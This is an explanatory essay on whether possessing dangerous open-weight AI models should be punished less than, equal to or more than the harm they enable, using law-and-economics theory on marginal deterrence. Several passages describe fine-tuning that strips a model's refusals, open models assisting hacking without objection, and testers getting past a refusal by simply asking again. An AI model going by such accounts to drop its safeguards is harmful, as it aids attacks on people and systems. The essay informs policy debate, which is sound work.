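# Penalties for possessing dangerous AI models and tools, compared with penalties for the harm they enable

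## What does it mean to punish possession of a dangerous AI model?

A possession offence is the crime of having something under one's control, even if one never uses it. Governments have long applied such offences to guns, explosives and drugs, and some lawmakers now want to apply them to AI. Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to possess a program made for generating sexual images of children. A bill in the US Congress would ban acquiring a superintelligent system, with prison terms of up to 20 years for some violators, as Tom's Guide reported in *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Anyone drafting such a law has to decide how its penalty should compare with the penalty for the harm the model might help cause. The penalty ordering is the resulting ranking of penalties for possession, preparation, attempt and the harm itself.

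An example with one man and one file can show the steps. The file is a capable AI model that its developer has put online for anyone to download.

1. He downloads the file and keeps it on his own computer.
2. He retrains it so that it no longer refuses to help with break-ins, and uses it to study a hospital's computer network.
3. He sets it to attack that network, and the hospital's security staff stop it.
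4. He tries again, the hospital's systems fail, and a patient dies.

The state can punish the man for the download alone only if it has made possessing the file a crime. The retraining and the scouting may amount to a preparatory offence, which is a crime of taking steps towards a later crime, short of attempting it. The failed attack is an attempt, because he has begun to carry out the crime. The patient's death is realised harm, meaning injury, death or loss that has happened, and the charge may now be homicide. At each later step, a court can be surer of how dangerous the man is, but the hospital has less time to protect itself. Punishing him early could prevent the death, but it leaves doubt about whether he would ever have caused one.

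### Weights, and why a copy is unlike a gun

The man has a set of model weights on his computer, the learned numbers that make an AI model work. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, explains that training sets the weights' values by running the model through a very large number of examples, and that these values then determine the model's output for any input. An open-weight model has weights that anyone may download and run.

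Most people use advanced AI through a website or by connecting their own software to the developer's machines, so they never hold the model's weights. The developer can watch for misuse, ban a customer or withdraw the model. If the man had planned his attack through such a service, the company would have had his requests and could have cut him off. With the weights at home, he sends nothing to anybody. That privacy benefits a clinic with confidential records, but NTIA points out that it also limits anyone's ability to monitor misuse. Lawmakers consider punishing possession in large part because, once someone has downloaded a model, there may be nobody other than the police who can step in before the harm.

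When police seize a gun, the owner no longer has it, but a model's weights are a file, which people can share while keeping their own copy. Removing weights from Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, does not delete the copies people have already downloaded and can pass on by other routes. The French company Mistral released one of its models through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed to be outside any single party's control. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from a Brussels think tank, says open weights have "no undo button". A vial of virus is a closer comparison, since a virus can also multiply, but only someone with the right skill and equipment can grow it.

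The owner can also change what the file does. Fine-tuning, or further training on a small set of new examples, takes far less money and expertise than building a model, and it can remove the refusals the developer trained in. A model that looked safe when downloaded may not be safe a week later, so a law that defined banned models by their condition at release would not cover the owner's changes.

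A model is easier to copy than to run, though. The largest models need more computing power than most people own, and NTIA observes that they are more likely to depend on commercial data centres, where legal demands such as takedown requests can have some effect. The most capable models therefore spread less freely in usable form than the comparison with a pirated film suggests, since a film plays on any laptop.

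### Why the question is live in 2026

This matters mainly because downloadable (open-weight) models are capable. In mid-2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured how far they lag behind closed models at hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* compared two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed ones on 70 hacking tasks and on simulated networks that a model must take over step by step. The open models performed about as well as the best closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, whereas the lag had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The models' safeguards barely hindered the testing. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and the testers simply asked again.

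In December 2026 AISI announced that two closed OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, which the public cannot download, had taken control of a hardened simulated company network in every run they completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the median run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching the network, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The result therefore doesn't prove that either model could break into a real, well-defended company.

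If the 4-to-7-month lag held, a model of similar skill would be free to download by about the middle of 2027. That is far from certain. AISI warns that its figure does not predict whether open models will match the jumps that closed ones made from April 2026 onwards. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that in a joint British and American test in July, Kimi K3, then the strongest open-weight model at hacking, was still well behind the leading US models. The test also found that Kimi K3 helped with offensive work without objection, so on this evidence the safeguards that come with a downloadable model will not do much to stop a determined owner.

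### What counts as possession

In law, possession means control plus some knowledge. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a template the American Law Institute wrote for US states, possession counts as an act if the person knowingly obtained the thing, or knew he controlled it for long enough to have been able to give it up. Someone who finds a dangerous model's weights in a shared folder, without having asked for them, and promptly deletes them has not possessed them in this sense.

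A person can possess something without having it at hand. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong distinguishes actual possession, where the item is on the defendant or very near him, from constructive possession, where it is in an area he controls, such as his house or car. More than one person can possess the same thing. By that reasoning, a man who keeps a model's weights on a rented server possesses them, and the company that owns the server might too if it knew what it was storing. It is harder to say that a customer who only sends questions to a hosted model possesses it, because he has no control over the file.

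The knowledge part is where AI strains the old rules. New Jersey Courts instruct juries that a possessor must know that he has the item and must also know what it is. Official commentary published by the Hawaii State Legislature keeps those two apart: the "thing possessed" is the physical object, and whether the holder knew its particular qualities is a separate question about his state of mind. With a pistol the questions nearly merge, since anyone who sees it knows what it does. With weights they come apart. The man knows perfectly well that he has a file of a certain name and size, and may have no idea whether it can break into a hospital. (The Hawaii commentary also shows that its drafters had objects in mind. The British act avoids the difficulty by defining "thing" to include a program, electronic information and even a service.)

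A legislature has to choose what the holder must know or intend to be guilty. Where a statute does not specify a state of mind, the *Model Penal Code* requires at least recklessness, the conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A hobbyist who had read warnings about a model and downloaded it anyway could be guilty under that standard even if he meant no harm. Requiring knowledge would protect him only in part, because the code generally treats a person who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists as knowing it. The most demanding option is to require further intent, meaning proof that the holder knew he had the model and also meant to use it for a crime. An offence with that requirement is close to a preparatory offence, which makes a heavy sentence easier to justify.

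### Tools built for crime and models that could be misused

How much a law needs to require intent beyond possession depends on what it bans. The British offence covers things "made or adapted" for creating abuse images. Few people have an honest reason to own such things, so possession is already strong evidence of what the owner intends, and the act can protect investigators and similar owners with special defences.

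A general-purpose model is a dual-use tool, one with both lawful and criminal uses, so a law has to describe it by what it could do. NTIA used a definition from a 2023 presidential order, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025. Under that definition, a "dual-use foundation model" is one trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of learned numbers, that performs at a high level on tasks posing a serious risk to security, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Examples include making it substantially easier for non-experts to produce biological or chemical weapons, and automating the discovery of security flaws. A model meets the definition even if its developer has fitted safeguards, and regardless of what its maker or owner wants it for.

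An offence on those lines would cover both the hospital's own security team and the intruder if they had downloaded the same file. It would also cover researchers. AISI notes that some safety research, including some of its own, requires access to weights. A drafter can avoid criminalising legitimate users with licences and exemptions, or by requiring proof of further intent, but not by describing the file more carefully, because the security team's file is identical to the intruder's.

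They stop being identical when the man retrains his copy. That makes retraining an attractive target for the law, although how much it adds to the danger depends on the underlying model. In August 2025, OpenAI trained its own open-weight model, gpt-oss, to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* reports that the result still fell short of o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below the "High" level for biological risk on its own scale. OpenAI was assessing its own release, and stronger open models have appeared since, but the result suggests that retraining for misuse does not by itself turn an ordinary model into an exceptional one.

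### Expected penalties and the three orderings

The sentence in the statute is only part of what a would-be offender faces, since he may never be caught. Economists of crime work with the expected penalty, which is the penalty multiplied by the chance of receiving it. Suppose that possession carries 10 years and the police find one holder in fifty:

10 years × 0.02 = 0.2 years, or about ten weeks.

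Suppose also that causing the patient's death carries 20 years and that the police solve 60% of such cases, so the expected penalty is 12 years. Raising the sentence for possession to 20 years to match would bring its expected penalty to only 0.4 years, given a 2% chance of punishment. The sentence would have to be 600 years to make the expected penalties equal. These figures are invented, but equal sentences will produce unequal expected penalties wherever possession is hard to detect. Arguments about fairness mostly concern the sentence set by law, while arguments about deterrence mostly concern the expected penalty.

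A legislature can punish possession of a dangerous model less severely than the harm it enables, for example with two years in prison for possessing the model and twenty for using it to cause a death. One argument for this is that someone who only possesses the model has hurt nobody, and many such people never will. The gap between the sentences also preserves marginal deterrence, the extra expected penalty that discourages an offender from going on to a worse act.

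The law can punish possessing a dangerous model and causing harm with it equally, with twenty years for each. This is most attractive when the harm would be enormous and the offender is judgment-proof, meaning he could not pay or suffer a penalty as large as the harm he caused. The threat of punishment after a catastrophe may then be too small to deter him, so the law has to impose its full penalty for possession, while people can still be saved.

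A law can also punish possession more severely than the harm it enables, for example with thirty years in prison for possessing a model file and twenty for causing a death with it. A supporter could argue that the police find so few people who possess these files that only a very long sentence would deter others. The supporter could add that many criminals can use copies of the same file, so keeping it and passing it on may endanger more people than any single crime committed with it.

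Some theorists would convict a gunman of the same crime whether or not his shot kills, because they think people are to blame only for what they control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Criminal Law* sets out this view and the objections to it. On this view, the man who attacked the hospital would be guilty of the same crime whether his attack failed or worked. But the argument does not justify punishing the download as severely as the attack, because he may not yet have decided to attack anyone at that point.

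Whether possession carries a heavier penalty than the harm it enables also depends on the harm. A flat maximum of twenty years for possession is lower than the penalty for a mass killing but higher than the penalty for a petty fraud, and the same downloaded file could be used for either.

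## Does a heavy penalty for possession make the final harm more likely?

A heavy penalty for possession gives people a reason not to acquire a dangerous model, but it also leaves those who acquire one anyway with less to lose by using it. Whether the penalty makes the final harm more likely depends mostly on whom it deters and, when the remaining holders decide whether to use the model, on how likely they think they are to be caught.

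### Robbers, thieves and marginal deterrence

Montesquieu raised this worry in *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), where he complained that France punished highwaymen equally whether they only robbed or also murdered. He claimed that robbers in Russia, where the two punishments were also equal, always killed their victims, but he gave no figures. In 1764 the Italian reformer Cesare Beccaria argued more generally that if two crimes do unequal damage but carry equal punishment, the law gives people no stronger reason to avoid the worse one, even when it benefits them more.

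Jeremy Bentham advised legislators to set punishments that would make a man "choose always the least mischievous of two offences" (quoted in Katyal, *Deterrence's Difficulty*, 1997). Where one offence leads to another, Bentham wanted the more serious one to carry the heavier punishment, so that the offender would have "a motive to stop at the lesser".

Economists then wrote little on the subject until Gary Becker's 1968 article, which suggested very high penalties for nearly everything. Polinsky and Shavell (1998) illustrate the reasoning with a fine in *Public Enforcement of Law*. A $4,000 fine with a 25% chance of detection gives an expected penalty of $1,000. A $10,000 fine with a 10% chance gives the same expected penalty, but the state needs fewer police. On that reasoning, the state should raise the fine to the most that offenders can pay.

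In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1974, first published in 1970), Stigler argued that offenders choose how much crime to commit as well as whether to commit any. If the state will execute a man for a minor assault, the penalty for murder gives him no further reason not to kill. A thief who will lose his hand over $5 might as well take $5,000. "Marginal costs are necessary to marginal deterrence," Stigler wrote, and the idea became known as marginal deterrence. He wanted both the penalty and the chance of detection to increase with the seriousness of the crime.

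Once the man has downloaded the model, he is in the same position as the thief. He has already committed the possession offence, so only the extra penalty for attacking the hospital still deters him.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented figures, that the police catch one in ten people who only possess a banned model and half of those who use it to cause serious harm. That use carries a 20-year sentence. Sentences run concurrently, so someone convicted of both possession and use serves 20 years in total.

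If possession carries a 5-year sentence, its expected penalty is 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 years. The expected penalty for use is 20 × 0.5 = 10 years, so going on to use the model adds 9.5 years. If the legislature raises the sentence for possession to 20 years, the expected penalty for possession quadruples to 2 years, and the extra penalty for use falls by about a sixth, to 8 years.

Even with equal sentences, the expected penalty here is much higher for use than for possession because the police are more likely to catch people who do harm. Raskolnikov (2016) similarly observes in *Six Degrees of Graduation* that even a fixed fine produces a higher expected penalty for more flagrant violations, because the authorities are more likely to punish them. If *p* and *q* are the chances of punishment for possession and for use, and *P* and *U* are the sentences, the extra expected penalty for use is *qU*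 − *pP*. Each year the legislature adds to *P* reduces this marginal deterrence by only *p* years, which is little when *p* is small.

But *p* is large for some holders. Suppose the man learns that investigators have his download records and will search his home within days. He is now sure he will be caught whether he stops or attacks. If possession carries a 5-year sentence, attacking would add 15 years. If it carries a 20-year sentence, attacking would add nothing. The heavier sentence removes the legal reason to hold back for the holder who has the least time to reconsider. A legislature that looked only at the average chance of detection, which is still one in ten, would miss this.

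The result changes if the courts add the sentence for possession to the sentence for use. The attacker then always faces 20 years more than someone who stops at possession, however heavily the law punishes possession.

| Holder's situation | Sentence for possession | Expected penalty if he stops | Expected penalty if he goes on | Extra for going on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 50% chances, no stacking | 5 years | 0.5 | 10 | 9.5 |
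| 10% and 50% chances, no stacking | 20 years | 2 | 10 | 8 |
| Certain of capture, no stacking | 5 years | 5 | 20 | 15 |
| Certain of capture, no stacking | 20 years | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 10% and 50% chances, stacked | 5 years | 0.5 | 12.5 | 12 |
| 10% and 50% chances, stacked | 20 years | 2 | 20 | 18 |
| Certain of capture, stacked | 5 years | 5 | 25 | 20 |
| Certain of capture, stacked | 20 years | 20 | 40 | 20 |

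With stacking, at the ordinary chances of capture, a heavier possession sentence even strengthens the deterrent against attacking, from 12 years to 18, because anyone convicted of the attack serves the possession sentence too. But this answers Stigler less fully than the figures suggest, because the added years come at the end of the sentence, when the offender cares about them least. Polinsky and Shavell note that people discount future years in prison, and that the first years may be the worst because of brutal treatment and the stigma of having been in prison at all. An offender who discounts the future at 10% a year gives a second 20 years only about 15% as much weight as the first 20. There is also a limit to how many years anyone can serve.

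### When equal sentences are defensible

Shavell (1992), in *A Note on Optimal Deterrence When Individuals Choose Among Harmful Acts*, examined when the law ought to grade its penalties for Stigler's reason. The answer depends on how the state finds offenders. Sometimes one general effort uncovers many kinds of offence at the same rate. A police officer at the roadside, to use Polinsky and Shavell's example, may notice a driver who drops litter as well as one who speeds. Both offences then carry the same chance of detection, so only a larger penalty can give people more reason to avoid the worse one. Under those conditions, Shavell found, penalties may need to rise more steeply with harm than they would if each person were considering only one possible offence. The steeper rise steers people who are not deterred from offending towards the less harmful act.

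The result fails if the state can set its enforcement effort separately for each act. Shavell found that the best penalties are then equal, though the state can still make the expected punishment higher for the worse act by pursuing it harder. Polinsky and Shavell suggest that police could discourage kidnappers from killing by putting more resources into catching those who kill. Wilde (1992), in *Criminal Choice, Nonmonetary Sanctions, and Marginal Deterrence*, found a related condition, that comparisons across crimes matter only if the costs of enforcement are joint.

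Dangerous models would fall under both kinds of enforcement. Police, much like the officer at the roadside, may find evidence of both offences together when they search a computer that holds the weights and the records of an attack. Other methods detect only one offence, as when a hospital's intrusion alarms detect use or a unit watching download sites detects possession. Shavell's finding therefore offers some support for equal sentences, provided that the state keeps attackers much more likely to be caught than mere holders, and that holders believe this. The man expecting a search does not believe it, so for him equal sentences mean equal expected penalties.

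Friedman and Sjostrom (1993), in *Hanged for a Sheep*, asked more broadly whether the worse crime should always carry the heavier punishment. The title comes from the proverb that one may as well be hanged for a sheep as for a lamb. They accept that the temptation to move up to a worse crime is some reason to lighten the penalty for the lesser one, but they show that the effect can also be the opposite. Even if the worse crime should carry the higher expected penalty, its sentence has to be longer only if offenders are equally likely to be caught for either crime.

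A heavy penalty for possession might also make the final harm less likely. Acquiring a model is a step toward attacking with it, whereas robbing without killing is an alternative to robbing and killing. Katyal gives the example of burglar's tools, which do little harm in themselves. Legislators may punish people for having them because they are used in burglary, so fewer people with tools may mean fewer burglaries. The same reasoning supports a heavy penalty for possessing a model, as long as the penalty deters people who would have attacked with it.

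### Fewer holders, who may be more dangerous

Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge that, to make penalties rise steeply, a state may have to set the lowest ones so low that they no longer deter people from the lesser offence. A light possession penalty would leave people who have a dangerous model or tool with a strong reason not to attack, but it might also lead many more people to acquire one.

As another invented example, suppose that 1,000 people would download a banned model if possession carried a 5-year sentence. Of these, 980 are hobbyists who would never attack anyone, and 20 are plotting attacks, which half of them carry out, making ten attacks. Raising the sentence to 20 years deters 300 of the hobbyists and two of the plotters. The number of holders falls by about 30%, which would look like a success in official figures, but 18 plotters remain. If the share of plotters who carry out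 an attack rises from one-half to more than five-ninths, there will be more attacks than before.

The example assumes that hobbyists are easier to deter than plotters. That seems likely, since a hobbyist gives up only a pastime. If the heavier sentence had deterred ten plotters instead of two, attacks would have fallen unless every remaining plotter went ahead. A legislature therefore needs to know whether the people who stop downloading are hobbyists or plotters, which a count of downloads would not show.

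At the ordinary chances of capture in the table, a heavy possession sentence cuts the extra penalty for use only from 9.5 years to 8, which seems unlikely to make many more plotters go ahead and attack a hospital. On those figures, the sentence would probably reduce attacks if it deterred even a few plotters. The danger comes from the minority who believe that the police are close. That minority grows if investigators warn suspects, or raid one member of a group and leave the others at large.

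Mistaken convictions also weaken the deterrent, because a person who thinks he may go to prison even if he obeys the law gains less by obeying it. Suppose the police investigate one person in ten, guilty or innocent, and the courts acquit 20% of the guilty and convict 10% of the innocent. Under Polinsky and Shavell's formula, with the 20-year sentence, breaking the law adds only (1 − 0.2 − 0.1) × 0.1 × 20 = 1.4 years to a person's expected sentence, instead of the 2 years it would add if the courts made no mistakes. Mistaken convictions are a real possibility with model weights, because an innocent holder may not know what his file can do.

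### How the penalty changes preparation

A heavier sentence for possession gives the holder more reason to hide the file. If encrypting it and working offline would cut the chance of detection from 10% to 5%, those precautions would reduce his expected sentence by three months when the penalty is 5 years and by a full year when it is 20. He therefore has reason to put four times as much effort into hiding, and the same precautions will still protect him if he later attacks. If they also reduce the chance that the police solve the attack from 50% to 40%, the expected penalty for use falls from 10 years to 8, so the possession penalty has weakened the deterrent against the harm in a second way.

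Hiding can also cut a person off from people who might have stopped him. Katyal observes that someone with a lawful job and a criminal sideline may give up the lawful job because colleagues could inform the police. A hobbyist with a banned model has a similar reason to stop talking to other hobbyists, including any who would have told him his plan was wrong or foolish.

The penalty also gives a plotter a reason to attack sooner. Stigler pointed out that the chance of at least one conviction grows with the number of offences. For possession, it grows with time. If the police have a 1% chance of finding the model in any month, they have about an 11% chance of finding it within a year. A plotter who attacks after one month instead of twelve therefore avoids about two years of expected punishment for possession if the sentence is 20 years, and about six months if it is 5 years. Hurrying may make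 him clumsy, which would help the hospital, but it also gives the police less time to find him and gives him less time to change his mind.

He may instead switch to a different tool. Katyal argues that marginal deterrence is one case of substitution, which is people moving from one activity to another when the first becomes less attractive. A penalty can push an offender towards a worse version of the same crime, an unrelated crime, or something lawful. To measure what the penalty achieves, we have to subtract the harm people do after switching from the harm it prevents.

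Katyal's main example is crack cocaine. A US law of 1988 set a minimum of five years in prison for possessing five grams of it, while a first offender possessing any amount of another drug for his own use faced at most one year. Between 1987 and 1996, the share of final-year school pupils who said they had tried crack fell from 5.4% to 3.3%, while the share for heroin rose from 1.2% to 1.8%. Katyal suggests that the penalties may have led some users to switch from crack to heroin. He offers this as a theory, since nobody had studied the connection. A separate household survey found a slight fall in heroin use over a similar period.

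If a penalty for possession steers people away from dangerous AI models, the benefit depends on what they use instead. A plotter who settles for a much weaker model that remains legal may fail, in which case the law has worked. One who uses a stolen account on a company's AI service leaves requests that the company can inspect. But he might also turn to ordinary hacking tools, or to a gun. A possession offence that covered only models above some level of ability would make models just below that level more attractive, and would do little good if those were nearly as dangerous.

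Finally, a heavy early penalty can remove an offender's reason to stop. Katyal describes this risk in American "three strikes" laws, which impose life imprisonment for a third serious offence. In a state without the death penalty, someone committing a third offence may choose a more extreme crime, or kill the witnesses, because the courts cannot punish him further. Similarly, if the attempt to attack the hospital already carries the maximum sentence, the man whose first attack failed has little legal reason not to try again, apart from the greater chance that the police will identify him.

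### Leaving a reason to stop

The most direct remedy is to increase the penalty as the offender gets closer to the harm. With a maximum of 20 years, a legislature might set 2 years for possession, 5 for preparation, 12 for an attempt and 20 for a death. The offender would then risk a longer sentence at each stage, as Bentham advised. If the legislature started at 15 years for possession, it would have only 5 left to divide among the three later steps. It could get around that limit only by raising the maximum or catching more of the people who go further.

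Mookherjee and Png (1994), in *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law*, support low penalties for the early steps. They studied a setting in which people choose how far to take an activity, and the state monitors every level of it equally but can prosecute and punish the levels differently. They found that for less harmful acts, the expected penalty should rise by less than the harm does, and that the law should leave some very minor acts unpunished. For AI, this would suggest not criminalising possession of models that add only a little to what a criminal could already do. The finding is less relevant to a model that could help to kill thousands of people, because possessing it may not be a minor act.

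A legislature could also give a defence to anyone who abandons his plan. The *Model Penal Code* already provides one for attempt, if the person gives up his criminal purpose completely and voluntarily. Possession would need a separate defence, because the crime is complete once the person knowingly has the file. The legislature would also have to decide whether to copy the code's definition of "voluntarily", which excludes a person who stops because he has come to think he is more likely to be caught. The exclusion makes moral sense, since he has not had a change of heart. But he is also the person who expects a search, and equal sentences give him no reason to hold back. Denying him the defence may put the hospital at greater risk.

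Surrender schemes would let people hand over a banned item without punishment, as in a gun amnesty. With model weights, though, the police can't be sure that the owner hasn't kept a copy. For AI, such a scheme would be useful mainly for the information owners could provide, such as who supplied the file, who else has it and whether anyone has retrained it. A scheme could require owners to disclose this and let investigators examine their machines, but the police would still have to trust them to some extent.

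Where full immunity seems too generous, the law can offer a reduced penalty for self-reporting. Polinsky and Shavell show that this need not weaken deterrence much. If the fine for an offence is $1,000 and the chance of detection is 10%, an offender who keeps quiet faces an expected fine of $100. A fine of $95 for self-reporting makes coming forward slightly better for him, deters almost as well, and saves the state the cost of finding him. With the same 10% chance of detection, the rule would reduce a 20-year possession sentence to a little under 2 years for anyone who came forward.

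The calculation holds only if the offender has to decide before he knows whether the police are investigating him. If he could still get the discount after they arrived, he would keep quiet, with a 90% chance of never being caught, and confess only if they came. His expected penalty would drop from 2 years to about 0.2. A legislature can prevent this by ending the offer once an investigation begins, but then a holder who is about to be caught again faces 20 years whether he attacks or not. An ordinary possession sentence of 5 years avoids much of this difficulty, because attacking would still add 15 years to his sentence, even with no discount. This is perhaps the strongest practical argument for keeping the possession penalty well below the penalty for the harm.

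### Offenders who do not weigh penalties

All of this assumes that offenders know the penalties and care about them, but often they know very little. Polinsky and Shavell point out that behaviour depends on the penalty people believe in, so a longer average sentence may have almost no effect if offenders have only a rough idea of the penalty. Ignorance weakens both the case for heavy penalties and the case against them. A man who does not know that possession carries 20 years will not avoid the download because of it, and he will not conclude that going on to cause harm cannot make his punishment worse. He could still reach that conclusion later if he learned the sentence from a news report of someone else's arrest.

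People acting in anger or on impulse can still weigh consequences. Katyal repeats a remark by the psychologist Richard Herrnstein that husbands and wives who throw dishes at each other do not usually throw the fine china. An attack with an AI model also takes some planning, so it is less likely than a bar fight to be purely impulsive.

An ideological attacker who regards prison as martyrdom will not respond to a longer sentence for possession or for use, so a heavy possession penalty neither deters him nor gives him less reason to hold back from an attack. The possession offence is useful against him because it allows the police to arrest him early and keep him where he can do no harm, which Polinsky and Shavell call incapacitation. The right length of sentence then depends on how long he will remain dangerous and not on the chance of catching him, so the argument that possession needs an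 enormous sentence because the police find so few holders does not apply. He may still respond to the chance of arrest, because an arrest before the attack would defeat his purpose.

The length of the sentence for use won't deter an attacker who minds going to prison but expects to die in the attack, because he does not expect to serve it. The sentence for possession does matter to him, because he would serve it if he changed his mind and the police found him. If he is certain that they would, giving up means 5 years in prison under a 5-year sentence and 20 years under a 20-year sentence. The penalty for possession therefore gives him a reason not to turn back, and a defence for abandoning the plan might do more to protect the hospital than any increase in the sentence.

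Heavy penalties can also deter the people around him from reporting him. A friend who kept a copy of the same model may be very afraid of prison, and may be the only person who knows about the plan. If possession carries 20 years and the law doesn't reduce the sentence for people who turn themselves in, the friend risks that sentence by going to the police.

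## When is it worth punishing possession as heavily as the harm?

Heavy punishment for possession makes most sense when the penalty for the harm cannot deter. A 20-year sentence for causing a death does little to protect a hospital from an attacker who expects to die in the attack, or who wants its result more than he fears prison. The state then has to deter him or stop him earlier. Even so, the sentence for possession need not be as long as the sentence for the harm, and for most model weights a shorter one would probably achieve nearly as much.

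### Punishing the act or the harm

A harm-based sanction applies only if harm occurs, while an act-based sanction applies to a dangerous act whether or not it causes harm. A fine for an oil spill is harm-based. A fine for breaking a safety rule is act-based, as is any penalty for possession. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of Public Law Enforcement and Criminal Law*, gives the example of an act with a 10% chance of causing $1,000 of harm. The state can charge $1,000 each time the harm occurs or $100 each time someone does the act. The expected payment is $100 either way, so someone who weighs costs and benefits will make the same choice under both rules.

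The act-based rule deters poorer people, because an offender needs only $100 to pay the penalty. But a court that punishes the act has to estimate the probability and size of a harm that has not happened, while a court that waits for the harm can measure it. Courts can use past spills to make these estimates for oil tankers, but nobody has comparable records of how often people who download a capable model go on to kill someone.

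Punishing dangerous acts whether or not they cause harm has another advantage, which is that it can deter equally well with shorter prison sentences. In Shavell's example of a man who shoots at someone, a law that punishes only those who hit their target needs a longer sentence to deter as well as a law that punishes everyone who fires. This part of the economic case for punishing before harm occurs is hard to reconcile with a proposal to punish possession at the maximum.

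### Offenders beyond the reach of a later penalty

Someone with $30,000 will treat a legal bill of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000, because he loses everything in both cases. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, used this example to show why liability fails to deter people who can cause more harm than they can pay for. An electricity company worth $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage, and might spend too little on running it safely. The state can require such companies to hold assets or insurance, but Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that this can keep people with few assets out of worthwhile activities.

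States usually punish serious crimes with prison. Posner (1985), in *An Economic Theory of the Criminal Law*, argues that the damages needed to deter these crimes would so often exceed what offenders could pay that the state has to use other punishments. Shavell's calculation for murder uses American figures from around 2000, when households headed by someone under 35 had a median net worth of about $9,000 and about 42% of reported murders led to imprisonment. If the state could only take money, a typical young murderer would face an expected penalty of at most $3,780.

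But prison sentences also have a maximum. *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) treats life imprisonment as the longest possible sentence, so the maximum is the same whether someone kills one patient or 10,000 people. Someone who wants the larger attack badly enough to accept that sentence is judgment-proof, much like the electricity company, though his limit is years in prison rather than money. The extreme case is an attacker who expects to die and so serve no sentence.

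An offender who expects to escape punishment differs from one who accepts the maximum penalty. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan note that economists have used "judgment proof" and "disappearing defendant" interchangeably, and propose keeping them apart. The two problems have different remedies. If an offender routes his attack through other people's computers and expects nobody to trace him, the state can hire better investigators or lengthen the sentence for use. Neither would help against someone who already accepts life in prison. Only that second offender gives the state a strong reason to impose the heaviest penalty for possession, and many hackers probably expect to escape instead.

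*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) lists four factors that should decide between rules before an accident and liability after it: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay, whether he would escape being sued, and what each system costs to run. A hobbyist may know less about his model than a government laboratory does, which favours early rules. But regulators can also misjudge risk, so it is generally best to use both, as Shavell found in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984). Using both does not require the penalty for possession to equal the penalty for harm.

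### The argument from attempts

The law of attempts is the nearest established example of punishing people before harm occurs. Shavell (1990) argues in *Deterrence and the Punishment of Attempts* that raising the chance of a penalty by punishing attempts costs less than catching more of the people who succeed. Police already come across many failed attackers while looking for successful ones.

Suppose, for illustration, that one attack in four succeeds, the police catch half of all attackers, and the sentence is 20 years. If the law punishes only successful attacks, the expected penalty for launching an attack is 20 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 2.5 years. If it punishes failed attacks equally, the expected penalty is 20 × 0.5 = 10 years. To reach 10 years by punishing only successful attacks, the legislature would need to set an 80-year sentence, which few offenders would live to complete.

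Shavell argues that if courts had full information about what an offender did, the penalty for an attempt could equal the penalty for causing the harm, because a shot that narrowly missed was about as dangerous as one that hit. Courts usually know less, particularly when someone interrupted the attempt early. Shavell contrasts a man who has already dropped a lethal dose of poison into his victim's drink with a man the police stop as he leaves a drugstore with poison. The first man's victim was nearly certain to die, so a full sentence is reasonable. The second man might never have used the poison, and might reasonably escape punishment altogether.

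Downloading a model is like leaving the drugstore, and the evidence is often weaker, since many people have good reasons to download the same file. The argument that detection takes little extra effort is also weaker for possession. Investigating a failed attack on a hospital leads police to the attacker, but usually not to the thousands of people who have the same model and have attacked nobody. Police would have to look for them separately, unless they happened to seize the records of a site that supplied the file.

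### Four conditions, tested on model weights

Punishing possession as heavily as the harm is easier to justify if the harm would be irreversible or very large. A company that loses money to fraud can recover some of it, and the threat of prison still deters most people from fraud. After a pandemic, no court could compensate the victims, and no sentence would be in proportion to the loss. Whether a model meets this condition depends on what it adds to its owner's abilities. A model that makes computer break-ins somewhat quicker does not meet it, even though a break-in at a hospital can kill a patient. A model that enabled an amateur to make a biological weapon would meet it, but the law would need evidence that the model could do this.

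The time between possession and use also matters. If an owner needs months to turn what he has into a weapon, the police can wait for clearer evidence and charge him with preparation. With a model already retrained for hacking, he could begin an attack on the day he downloads it. Biological weapons are slower, because he would still need materials and laboratory work. The models with the worst potential consequences would therefore probably leave the most time to intervene, which weakens the case for punishing their possession as heavily as the harm. A very short interval makes the possession offence less effective too, because the police are unlikely to find the file before the attack begins. The penalty could then work only by discouraging the download.

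Possession should be easier to detect than preparation, or the state gains little by punishing earlier. Some physical things meet this condition, such as a gun, which shows up on an airport scanner. Model weights mostly don't, because storing or retraining a model on a home computer gives no outward sign. Preparation becomes more visible once the man scans the hospital's network, because he is then probing computers that other people monitor. The exceptions for weights are places where a company keeps records, such as a download site or a data centre that rents out computing power.

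Finally, a heavy penalty does less harm when the thing has few lawful uses. Shavell describes a lost hiker who will not enter an empty cabin to phone for help because he fears a conviction for breaking in. Likewise, a clinic that keeps confidential records on its own machines might stop using a helpful open-weight model if a mistake about its legal status could put the manager in prison for 20 years. An exemption would help only if the clinic trusted the courts to apply it correctly. General-purpose weights clearly have too many lawful uses to meet this condition. A copy retrained to attack hospitals might meet it, although a security team could have made one to test its own defences.

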